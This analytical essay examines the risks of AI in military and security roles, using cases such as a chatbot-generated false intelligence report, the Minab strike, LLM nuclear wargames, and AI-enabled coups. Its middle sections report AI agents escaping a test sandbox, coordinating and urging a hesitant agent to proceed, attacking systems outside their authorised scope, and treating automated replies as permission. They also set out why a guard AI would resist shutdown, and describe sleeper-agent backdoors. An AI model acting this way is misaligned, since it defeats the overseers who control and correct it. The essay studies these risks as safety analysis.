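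## What happens when military decisions rest on AI judgement

Diplomats are still discussing what armies should be allowed to do with AI, but soldiers already use it to analyse intelligence and choose targets. Officially, people make the final decision. This protects against the AI's mistakes only if someone notices them in time.

### RYaN and the war scare of 1983

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told his officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war and ordered them to watch for signs of it. The KGB called the programme RYaN, from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack".

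A computer model in Moscow compared the power of the two superpowers. It fixed American power at 100 and calculated a Soviet score from about 40,000 weighted pieces of military, economic and political data. Soviet leaders regarded 60 as safe, but by 1984 the score had fallen to 45. These figures come from a 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which advised the White House. The falling score mattered because Soviet planners assumed that a much stronger enemy would be tempted to strike first, but it was not evidence that the Americans intended to attack.

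The other part relied on KGB officers in Western capitals, who looked for signs of preparation such as lit windows in defence ministries at night, unusually full car parks and blood donor drives. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, later said that many of his colleagues doubted the idea. They reported the signs anyway because Moscow had asked for them, and Moscow took the reports as confirmation.

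A hypothetical example shows the flaw in this method. Suppose officers watch for 300 signs, each of which appears by chance on 5% of ordinary days. On average, 15 signs will appear each day even if nobody is planning a war. If officers report only the signs they see, headquarters receives 15 warnings and isn't told that the other 285 signs were absent. Watching for more signs produces more warnings. To interpret them, headquarters would need to know how many signs appear before a real attack, but there had never been an attack to learn from.

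In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Moscow sent its officers abroad an urgent telegram about an alert at American bases, and Soviet commanders raised the readiness of some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland. Leonard Perroots, an American air force general, learned of this and advised against raising the alert level of Western forces in response. The exercise ended without incident.

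Historians disagree about how dangerous this was. The 1990 review concluded that Soviet leaders may really have feared an attack, but American intelligence analysts had judged in 1984 that those leaders saw no imminent danger. The historian Simon Miles argues that there was no war scare over the exercise, partly because RYaN was still under construction. Nobody has shown that the computer model caused the alert. RYaN is good evidence that a warning system can present its owners' fears to them as data, but much weaker evidence that doing so nearly caused a war.

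### The cargo of a Chinese ship

A chatbot's mistake brought American forces close to boarding a Chinese ship in the spring of 2026, according to the CNN reporters Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The United States was at war with Iran, and the ship was in the Middle East. Ynetnews summarises CNN's account, in which the error passed through five steps:

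1. A special operations headquarters in Hawaii supplied information about the ship's cargo manifest.
2. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered it into a chatbot. The system combined public sources with secret intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.
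4. Officers who received the report prepared to intercept the ship.
5. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it and found the mistake.

The third step caused much of the harm because it put the chatbot's claim in the usual format, which added no evidence and hid its source. An officer who reads a chatbot's answer may well doubt it, but the same claim in the usual format looks like the work of people who have checked it.

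A late decision to recheck the information stopped the operation. Officials told CNN that no single set of rules governs how staff must verify AI-generated information before acting on it. One source said there had been other such errors, so other false reports may have circulated without anyone rechecking them.

The account rests on unnamed sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, four sources described the move to intercept the ship, but only two said that armed personnel were ready to board and aircraft were in the air. CNN could not establish what the cargo was or which chatbot the analyst used. The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's opinion. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* repeats it in the headline, but nobody knows how Beijing would have responded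 to a boarding.

People have made a very similar mistake without AI. In 1993 the United States insisted that a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious, but the dispute did not lead to war.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The fullest account of the Pentagon's inquiry is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which draws on unnamed officials involved in the inquiry and reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) gives the UN fact-finding mission's figure of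 157 and reports that the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry in late October. Earlier reports gave higher figures, including at least 168 in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), which cited UN and Iranian officials.

The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the main American targeting database still listed it as a Guard facility. By 2017 walls separated the school from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. One analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main database.

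Before the war, staff fed the old record into Maven, software made by Palantir that combines more than 150 sources of data for commanders. The site was among the recommended targets for the first day. Staff had once needed hours to prepare such lists, but with Maven they did much of the work in minutes, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The officials told the Los Angeles Times that some staff at Central Command, which carried out the attack, relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag out-of-date information. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

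The Pentagon had also cut the teams that look for risks to civilians. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and nobody on these teams reviewed the site.

NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* blames AI, while former military officials cited by Military Times blame people for feeding Maven old data. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that no reporting shows an AI deciding by itself to attack a school. The same old data could have misled people working without AI. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, and Washington blamed outdated maps and databases. AI seems to have made things worse at Minab because it helped planners work faster than anyone could check the sites, and because some planners trusted it to do a check that it was not doing. Without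 the full inquiry, nobody outside the Pentagon can tell how much each contributed.

Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that UN investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. They said the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. Attackers have that duty whatever software they use.

### What a human approver can check

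*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence against it. People may act on wrong advice, as the analyst did with the Chinese ship. They may also overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm, as staff at Central Command apparently did. Warning people to distrust machines would not have helped the officers who received the report about the ship, because they didn't know a machine had helped write it.

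Reviewers also need time to check what they approve. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 targets, and 20 are wrong because the records are old. Reviewers who spend half an hour on each target can study recent images, search for public websites and consult other databases, and they find 16 of the 20 errors. Reviewers who spend one minute on each can confirm only that the proposal matches the records, and they find one.

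| Time per target | Total work | Ten reviewers, 12 hours a day | One reviewer, 12 hours a day | Wrong targets left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 500 hours | About 4 days | About 42 days | 4 |
| 1 minute | 17 hours | Under 2 hours | About 1.4 days | 19 |

The numbers are invented, but they show how a commander can keep a person in charge of every decision and still lose nearly all the benefit. The hurried reviewers would also have little reason to slow down, because they would be right 98% of the time if they approved everything without looking.

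People who approve a machine's recommendations do better when they know something the machine does not. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reported a false alarm, reasoning that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also knew that the system was new and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. A reviewer who has only the AI's summary cannot reason like this, and asking a second AI to read the same record does not help.

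### Language models in simulated crises

Even an AI with accurate information could give dangerous advice. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will stay in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. But language models could still shape the options those people consider.

Researchers have tested AI models in imaginary crises. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises an early study that Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published in 2024. Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human experts. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had newer models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Jensen and colleagues asked models to choose between fixed options in scenarios that experts wrote.

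| Study | Models | Size | Main result | Human players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Five, including GPT-4 and Claude 2 | Ten runs per model in each of three scenarios | All escalated at first; most had rare violent or nuclear outbursts | None |
| Lamparth and colleagues | Several OpenAI models | One crisis between America and China | Broad agreement with people, but models could be more aggressive | 214 experts |
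| Payne | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash | 21 games, 329 turns | Tactical nuclear weapons used in 95% of games | None |
| Jensen and colleagues | Eight American and Chinese models | 151 scenarios, 380,560 answers | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers about escalation | None |

The gap between 95% and 2% is smaller than it looks, because Payne counted games and Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, with two players choosing each turn, or about 31 decisions per game. If each decision had a 1% chance of being a nuclear attack, about 27% of games would include at least one.

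The rules of Payne's game explain some of the rest. On each turn, the player who acted more forcefully generally gained territory in proportion to the difference in force, and a large enough lead won the game. Using nuclear weapons against conventional forces also gave a player an advantage. Payne found it alarming that no model ever made even a small concession, but a concession would have moved the player closer to defeat. Without a comparison with human players under the same rules, nobody can tell how much of the aggression came from the models and how much from the game.

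Payne's comparison between games with and without a deadline is more informative, because the rules for gaining territory did not change. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. It lost all its decisive open-ended games and won 75% of those with a deadline. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so time pressure may not be the whole explanation. Even so, an army that had tested this model only in open-ended games would have thought it cautious, perhaps too cautious.

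Payne also built in random accidents that made some actions more extreme than the player intended. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, both times because an accident escalated a choice that was already extreme. In a real crisis too, a leader who orders an action just short of catastrophe depends on everyone else to carry out the order exactly.

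Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, shuffling the order of the options. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the prompts about escalation. For 24%, the same model chose a nuclear threat or attack in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. An official who asked once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice. A model can also be consistent without being cautious. Gemini was the most consistent model on these prompts and also the most likely to choose nuclear use, though it did so in only 1.9% of its answers.

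The models' advice also depends on the details of the question. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or attack in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This difference may partly reflect how the two countries' strategies really differ. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) reports that all eight models in a simulated crisis over Greenland escalated more when the scenario emphasised coercion. According to Jensen and colleagues, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English.

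None of these simulations can show how often an AI would cause a real war. The models had no allies to consult, and nobody would die if they were wrong. Fixed options can also distort the results. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject every option in a sample of questions about arms control, they did so in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation instead. Armies may give a model special instructions, secret data and human supervisors, any of which could change its advice. A model may also answer differently if it recognises a test, a problem that the title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) states plainly. (Whether a model would obey an order to stop is a separate question.)

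The results show that an army cannot treat an AI's judgement as fixed. It would have to repeatedly test the exact system it planned to use, with different wording and under time pressure.

### Human misjudgement

People also make terrible mistakes, sometimes when a machine has the correct information. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, but the ship's computers recorded that it was climbing. More recently, another cruiser, the *Gettysburg*, fired at two friendly fighter jets within about a minute and hit one, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq after their governments claimed that it had chemical and biological weapons,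 but inspectors found no stockpiles.

An AI might have helped in some of these cases. It does not panic when a missile seems to be approaching, and it has no career to protect by telling a president what he wants to hear. Straight Arrow News' *The military's new AI says 'hypothetical' boat strike scenario 'unambiguously illegal'* describes a Pentagon chatbot that was asked about an order for a second strike on two survivors clinging to a wrecked boat. It replied that troops would have to disobey the order. The evidence is thin, just an image posted online and one unnamed source who tried a similar question. Still, a junior officer might have found it harder to tell a commander the same thing. However, developers often train chatbots to please their users, and a model whose advice changes under a deadline is not reliably calm.

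Better information is a stronger argument for AI. At Minab, the analyst's note from 2019 was in one system and the target list in another. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* notes that AI is supposed to close such gaps. Palantir has since added a feature to Maven that looks for reasons to disqualify a target, and a person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it has already caught some anomalies. If the feature wrongly flags a target, an officer loses some time. If it misses a school, the result is no worse than before, as long as officers don't check less carefully because they trust the feature.

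A fair comparison would give the same cases to people alone, AI alone and people with AI. An army could add known schools and hospitals, under old military labels, to a list of thousands of genuine targets and count how many of them each group approved. It could repeat the test with less time per target, and with some of the AI's recommendations deliberately wrong. The results would show whether human reviewers catch these errors, and how fast they can work before they start to miss them.

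A security AI would have to do much better than an average officer, because its errors would spread further. When one ship's crew misreads a radar screen, crews elsewhere may read theirs correctly. But if every headquarters relied on the same model, they could all make the same mistake at once, and each would take the others' agreement as confirmation.

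## Whether the AI would keep to its task

Even if its operators never misused it, an AI with perfect information could do terrible harm if it pursued the wrong goal, or pursued the right one by means that nobody had authorised.

### Stating the goal

Suppose a government tells a security AI to minimise deaths from conflict. The country has a restless province and a border dispute with a weaker neighbour, part of whose land it occupies. The AI correctly estimates the results of five policies over ten years (the numbers are invented):

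| Policy | Deaths from conflict | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 10,000 | The grievances remain |
| Negotiate self-government for the province and a new border | 4,000 | People gain rights they had lacked |
| Ban protest and arrest the organisers | 1,500 | Millions lose the freedom to object |
| Freeze the border where the last invasion left it | 1,200 | Families who fled can never go home |
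| Disarm the neighbour | 300 | The neighbour has to accept whatever its rival demands |

The AI chooses to disarm the neighbour, because a country without an army gives in instead of fighting. It has not malfunctioned or misunderstood its instructions. Negotiation, which most people would prefer, ranks fourth among the five options.

The government could add the missing items to the goal, but it would then have to decide how many deaths it would accept to preserve the right to protest. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) relays Luke Muehlhauser's warning that every moral theory proposed so far would have undesirable results if a superintelligent machine carried it out. For example, a machine told to satisfy people's preferences might alter their brains so that they wanted things that were easy to provide. A security AI might similarly make people docile if that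 were easier than settling their disputes.

### Two repairs

Goertzel's goals for his AI Nanny include two possible repairs. One is the rule against doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose. This would rule out many horrors but give minorities little protection. If the restless province has five million people, about 0.06% of the world's population, all of them could object to the ban on protest without coming near a majority, and most people elsewhere may never have heard of the province. Giving every affected group a veto would protect the province, but it would also let a warlord's followers veto his disarmament. A persuasive AI could also satisfy the rule by changing the majority's opinion.

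The other repair requires the Nanny to listen to thoughtful people who believe that it has misread its goals. But the Nanny would judge who counts as thoughtful and whether they are right, and the people who could tell it most about the province might be the organisers it had arrested. The rule also covers only misinterpretation. If the AI has correctly understood a bad goal, people need to change the goal, and Goertzel's Nanny has a strong inhibition against that. When a critic raised this, Goertzel called it "a tough problem, without a perfect solution".

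### Whether a nanny is easier to make safe

Even a repaired Nanny faces Muehlhauser and Salamon's objection that making it safe would require solving most of the problems of making a more ambitious AI safe. Although the Nanny's job is protective and temporary, its builders must still state a goal that they would endorse after seeing it carried out, get the machine to adopt it, and keep some way to correct their mistakes. If the objection is right, people would hardly need a Nanny by the time they could build one safely, so building it would not give them more time to solve these problems.

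Goertzel replies that the Nanny avoids one very hard problem. An AI that repeatedly redesigned itself would have to preserve its goals through every change, and nobody knows how to ensure that. The Nanny would not be allowed to redesign itself radically. This is a fair point, but the AI in the table went wrong without changing itself. Goertzel also sees no reason for the Nanny to become a selfish dictator, since "power corrupts" describes human psychology, but the AI in the table went wrong without being selfish.

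Goertzel's main defence is that the Nanny needs only to be better than the alternatives. That is the right test, but the alternatives include inspected treaties and better protection against disease, as well as doing nothing. A failed Nanny would also be much harder to replace than a failed treaty. Goertzel does say people should get a feel for the Nanny before giving it too much power.

Turchin answers the objection by proposing to use only narrow AI. He cites Alex Mennen's argument that AI is easier to align if it doesn't improve itself, partly because people can monitor its goals. A program that only matches faces, for example, doesn't make plans for the province. This is a better reply than Goertzel's, but it gives up some of the protection. Turchin concedes that a world government without more advanced AI might fail to foresee new dangers, and that one with it would face the control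 problem again.

### Why a guard has reason to stay switched on

People who may have given an AI the wrong goal need it to be corrigible, meaning that it lets them correct it or shut it down. Corrigibility is especially hard to combine with the task of preventing attacks. Suppose the AI predicts two attacks next year if it keeps running and ten if somebody switches it off. It then expects a shutdown to lead to eight more attacks, so its goal gives it the same reason to prevent the shutdown as to prevent the attacks.

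Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a general form of this argument from Steve Omohundro and Bostrom: an agent with almost any goal is more likely to achieve it if it survives and has more resources. Goertzel thinks Omohundro's case depends on competition between AIs of similar strength, and his Nanny would have no such competitors. But the example of the eight attacks involves no competing AI. Goertzel's Nanny would also have the explicit goal of staying more powerful than any human for 200 years.

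In principle, even a translation program would have a reason to avoid being shut down if its goal were to translate as much as possible. A security AI also has good grounds for suspecting any shutdown order, because an enemy would want to disable a country's defences before attacking. Requiring several officials to sign the order would help to prove that it was genuine, but the officials could still have been deceived or threatened.

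Designers might hope that the AI would defer to people because it knows it could be wrong. Suppose it is considering an action that saves 100 lives if it is right and costs 100 if it is wrong. The AI puts the chance that it is right at *p*. Officials, whose errors are unrelated to the AI's, judge such cases correctly with probability *r*. The expected numbers of lives saved are:

acting alone = 100*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 100(2*p* − 1)

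letting officials decide = 100*pr* − 100(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) = 100(*p* + *r* − 1)

Letting officials decide is better only if *r*, the chance that they are right, is greater than *p*, the AI's confidence that it should act. If officials are right 90% of the time, an AI that is 60% sure expects to save 20 lives by acting alone and 50 by deferring. An AI that is 95% sure expects to save 90 by acting alone and 85 by deferring, so it overrides them. A security AI with secret sources and very fast analysis would often consider itself the better judge, sometimes mistakenly. People need it to stop when told to, even when it is sure they are wrong, and uncertainty alone won't make it do that.

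The designers could instead adjust the AI's score, crediting it after a shutdown with the eight attacks it would have prevented. It would then gain nothing by resisting shutdown, but it would also have no reason to keep the off switch working. If the credit were slightly too high, the AI would benefit from being switched off and might frighten its operators into switching it off.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

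In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were taking a hacking test, with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. They were supposed to work separately and without the internet. Instead, they found ways to exchange messages and get online, then searched other companies' systems for answers. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible.

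The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. This persistence is worrying in a security AI, which would always have an unfinished task because nobody can prevent every attack. Many of the agents carried on for days after finding the answer they needed, because they wrongly believed that the test would also check how they had obtained it.

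Some agents recognised the limits they were crossing. One paused after reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems. Another agent then set it a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. OpenAI uses this exchange to show how agents could adopt goals from one another. An enemy might try to influence a security AI this way by posing as one of its copies.

People also missed chances to intervene. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not know how significant this was. Repairs in July happened to erase the agents' message board, but the agents had built another by 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on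 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made it public.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the guardrails on its public products would have identified the behaviour as unsafe. Outsiders can do little to check this. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked the research firms METR and Redwood Research for an independent analysis, but only of the events of 7 to 13 July, a period that started long after the behaviour began. The agents were trying to pass a test, so the incident is weak evidence about whether an AI would resist being switched off.

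### The British tests

AISI, the British testing institute, also had an accident that month. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the rest. AISI had authorised attacks only on a simulated network, but OpenAI notes that nobody had told the agents what they were allowed to do on the open internet. A human contractor might also misjudge such vague instructions, but probably would not attack people outside the exercise.

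AISI later tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, where it could not harm anyone. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed such attacks, so vague wording was not the only cause.

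Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A security AI that must ask permission is therefore safer only if a person is there to answer and the AI acts only on explicit approval.

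AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such attacks, so the 29.2% figure does not measure how often the public version would attack. Astra may also have noticed signs that it was in a simulation. That could have made it bolder, because no real person would be harmed, or more careful, because it suspected a test. AISI concludes only that Astra might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

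OpenAI reports that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. This result and AISI's could both be correct, because ordinary programming offers few reasons to attack anybody. AISI's exercise is closer to the work of a security AI.

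Even a perfect record on 54,000 tasks would leave considerable doubt. If a system fails in none of *n* independent trials, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, by the usual 95% standard. For 54,000 tasks, that is 1 in 18,000. At that rate, a security AI that took a million actions a year could exceed its authority more than 50 times a year, and more often if real crises differed from the tests.

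### What the developers changed

In late September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead. The decision is encouraging because it shows that a developer can find this fault before release and accept a delay. But a company that shelves a product loses some sales, whereas a government that found the same fault in its only defence system during a war might feel it had to keep using the system.

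After the July break-in, OpenAI locked away the research model, delayed training its most advanced models and set stricter alignment requirements. It now isolates its test computers more thoroughly and uses more computing power to monitor the agents' written reasoning. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI resumed training its most capable systems only after cutting off their internet access. AISI has also tightened the security of its tests.

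Isolation works by keeping the AI away from things it could damage. A government could not isolate a security AI, because the AI would need access to the networks or weapons it was supposed to control. Better training and monitoring would still be useful, although AISI warns that monitoring may become less reliable as models become harder to oversee. It also says that testers need to find kinds of failure that earlier models never showed, and that nobody yet knows how to do this fully.

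### One error everywhere

If a single AI guards everything, its weaknesses are everywhere too. Suppose a new type of attack has a 5% chance of defeating any given defence, and an enemy uses it on 100 power stations:

| Defence | Average number of stations lost | Chance of losing 20 or more | Chance of losing all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different, independent system at each station | 5 | About 1 in 10 million | Practically zero |
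| The same AI at every station | 5 | 5% | 5% |

A country can cope with losing five power stations much more easily than with losing all of them. A government that compared only average losses would miss this reason to avoid the single AI, because the average is the same in both cases.

A second AI that supervised the first might share its faults, even if it came from a different supplier. Models from two rival companies exceeded their authority in AISI's July exercise, and GPT-5.6 Sol agents repeated one of the research model's attacks on Hugging Face. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention the "flash crash" of 2010, when rapid automated trading contributed to a sudden fall in share prices. The trading programs belonged to many firms but were reacting to the same market.

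A single system does have advantages, since engineers can correct a fault once for everybody and attackers cannot hide in the gaps between separate systems. For this reason, Turchin wants his AI Police to have no blind spots, but he worries that a centralised system often has one at its own centre. He suggests that a network without a centre, or a society in which everyone can observe everyone else, might avoid the problem, though he does not work out either idea. A power station can get some protection from safeguards that share none of the AI's faults, such as a mechanical limit on how far a valve can open and technicians who can run the plant by hand.

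## Who could seize or misuse the system

An AI that always obeyed orders would make the people giving them far more powerful, even though it would not act on its own. A ruler who controlled a security AI could use it against rivals, protesters or parliament, with much less help than past rulers needed.

### Why rulers have needed helpers

No ruler can personally arrest thousands of people. The philosopher David Hume observed in 1741 that a sultan might drive his subjects like animals, but he had to persuade his own guards. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. The KGB's Alpha unit would not storm the parliament building where the hardliners' opponents had gathered, and the coup collapsed within three days.

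Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders, each with a 90% chance of obeying, and one refusal is enough to stop it. The plotters' chance of success is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If machines that always obey replace 17 of the commanders, their chance rises to 73%.

Many commanders wait to see which side is winning before deciding whether to obey, so their decisions are not independent. In Beijing in 1989 a Chinese general refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square, but other units obeyed and killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands. Refusal is therefore an unreliable check. The possibility of refusal still deters some plotters, because they cannot know beforehand who will obey and may expose themselves by asking.

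A security AI could weaken this check even if it only gave warnings, because it could show the ruler which officers were wavering. If it could also act, the ruler would no longer need those officers.

### Three ways to take control

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group could use AI to seize power. The danger comes from people, as Filan's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) makes clear, so it exists even if the AI has no ambitions of its own.

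A head of state could openly demand an AI loyal to them, which would sound reasonable because armies are supposed to obey their commander. But human soldiers also have a duty to refuse plainly illegal orders, and an AI built only to obey would carry them out. A security AI is especially easy to misuse this way because its job already includes stopping rebels and plotters. A president who can decide who counts as a threat can add the opposition to the list, then postpone an election for security reasons, and there may be no single event that people could identify as a coup.

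Someone could instead give the AI a hidden loyalty. An employee of the developer, or a foreign spy, might train it to behave normally until it received a secret signal. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) showed that a simple version is possible by training language models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. A lasting loyalty to one person, however, would be much more complicated than a response to a date. Davidson and his co-authors add that an AI with a hidden loyalty could pass it on if developers let it help train its successors.

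Testing alone is a poor defence against such a signal. If it were a string of eight random letters, inspectors trying a million strings a day would need about 570 years to test all of the roughly 209 billion possibilities. They would do better to examine the training records and the model's internal workings, though nobody can yet examine those workings thoroughly.

The third danger is exclusive access. A few executives or officials might have an AI much better at strategy, hacking and weapons design than anything available to the people meant to restrain them. The builders of a security AI would have this advantage before they handed the system over, and they could cite national security as a reason to keep its abilities secret. Developers already use models that aren't available to the public, such as the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

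Nobody has yet carried out a coup by replacing people with AI, and machines cannot yet patrol a city without human help. A usurper who succeeded would then have few people left to help control the AI.

### Theft and sabotage

Outsiders might also steal the AI. A thief who copied the model would not get its cameras or weapons, but could practise against the copy until an attack worked. Security agencies do not always keep their own tools safe. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency. A month later, malicious software called WannaCry used one of them to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including some in British hospitals.

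A saboteur could get the system to arrest an innocent rival by feeding it false reports, without tampering with the model itself. An enemy could also bribe or threaten the operators. If a government gives the controls to fewer people, it has fewer to protect, but each becomes a more valuable target.

### What China built in Xinjiang

China has already used a system to select people for investigation on a large scale. Police use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang, a western region with about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Officials describe it as part of a campaign against violent terrorism, which they began after several deadly attacks. Human Rights Watch (2019) learned what the platform does by reverse-engineering the mobile app that officials use to connect to it.

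Officials used the app to record details such as people's height, blood type and religious practice. The platform also tracked phones, identity cards and vehicles. It flagged people for using an unusual amount of electricity, using a phone registered to somebody else, or leaving their home area without permission. Officials were also told to watch for people who avoided their neighbours or often used the back door.

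According to a leaked bulletin that journalists later published, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, or 64%, to "education and training" and placed another 706 in criminal detention. Human Rights Watch cites credible estimates that the authorities held up to a million people in political education camps.

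Human Rights Watch (2020) also analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture, whom the platform had apparently flagged before officials evaluated them. Only about one entry in ten mentioned terrorism or extremism. One woman was listed because of four phone calls from abroad, which turned out to be from her sister. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch called such technology a "pseudoscientific fig leaf" for repression, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s big data policing platform ‘arbitrarily’ targets Uygurs in Xinjiang*.

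The platform only issued warnings, and officials decided what to do with them. This did not protect the people it flagged, because the officials' superiors wanted arrests and the app scored officials on how well they carried out their tasks. A high rate of false alarms makes little difference to a government that does not mind detaining innocent people. China credits its policies with ending terrorist attacks in the region. Imprisoning up to a million people might well prevent some attacks however the authorities chose them, so the claim is not evidence that the platform can identify terrorists.

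### What Congress stopped, and what continued

In 2002 the US defence research agency DARPA began Total Information Awareness, a surveillance programme led by John Poindexter, a retired admiral. Analysts would have searched records of purchases, travel, phone calls and medical treatment for signs of a terrorist plot. Jonas and Harper later argued that this kind of pattern-based search could not work. The office's logo, which showed an eye on top of a pyramid looking at the globe, did not reassure the public. Congress stopped the programme before it was finished.

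Early in 2003 Congress barred the government from using the system on Americans without congressional approval. DARPA renamed the programme Terrorism Information Awareness, but in September Congress closed the office and cut off its funding. The law let agencies keep some of the tools for foreign intelligence, and lawmakers put the details in a classified annex. In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported that two important parts had moved, under new names, to a research group at the National Security Agency's headquarters. He also reported that the research on protecting privacy did not continue.

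Congress was able to act because the programme was public and unfinished, and because Congress controlled the money. Stopping a secret system that was already running would be harder, especially if the president said switching it off would let terrorists attack. Even in 2003, Congress closed the office but some of the work continued.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

If a government buys its security AI from a company, the company might refuse to let it be misused. A dispute in 2026 tested how effective such a refusal is. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.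 In autumn 2025, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept those two.

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that AI could combine the scattered records agencies already buy into a detailed picture of anybody's life. He argued that the law had not caught up. He also objected to fully autonomous weapons because he thought current AI was too unreliable to control them, though he thought such weapons might eventually be vital to national defence.

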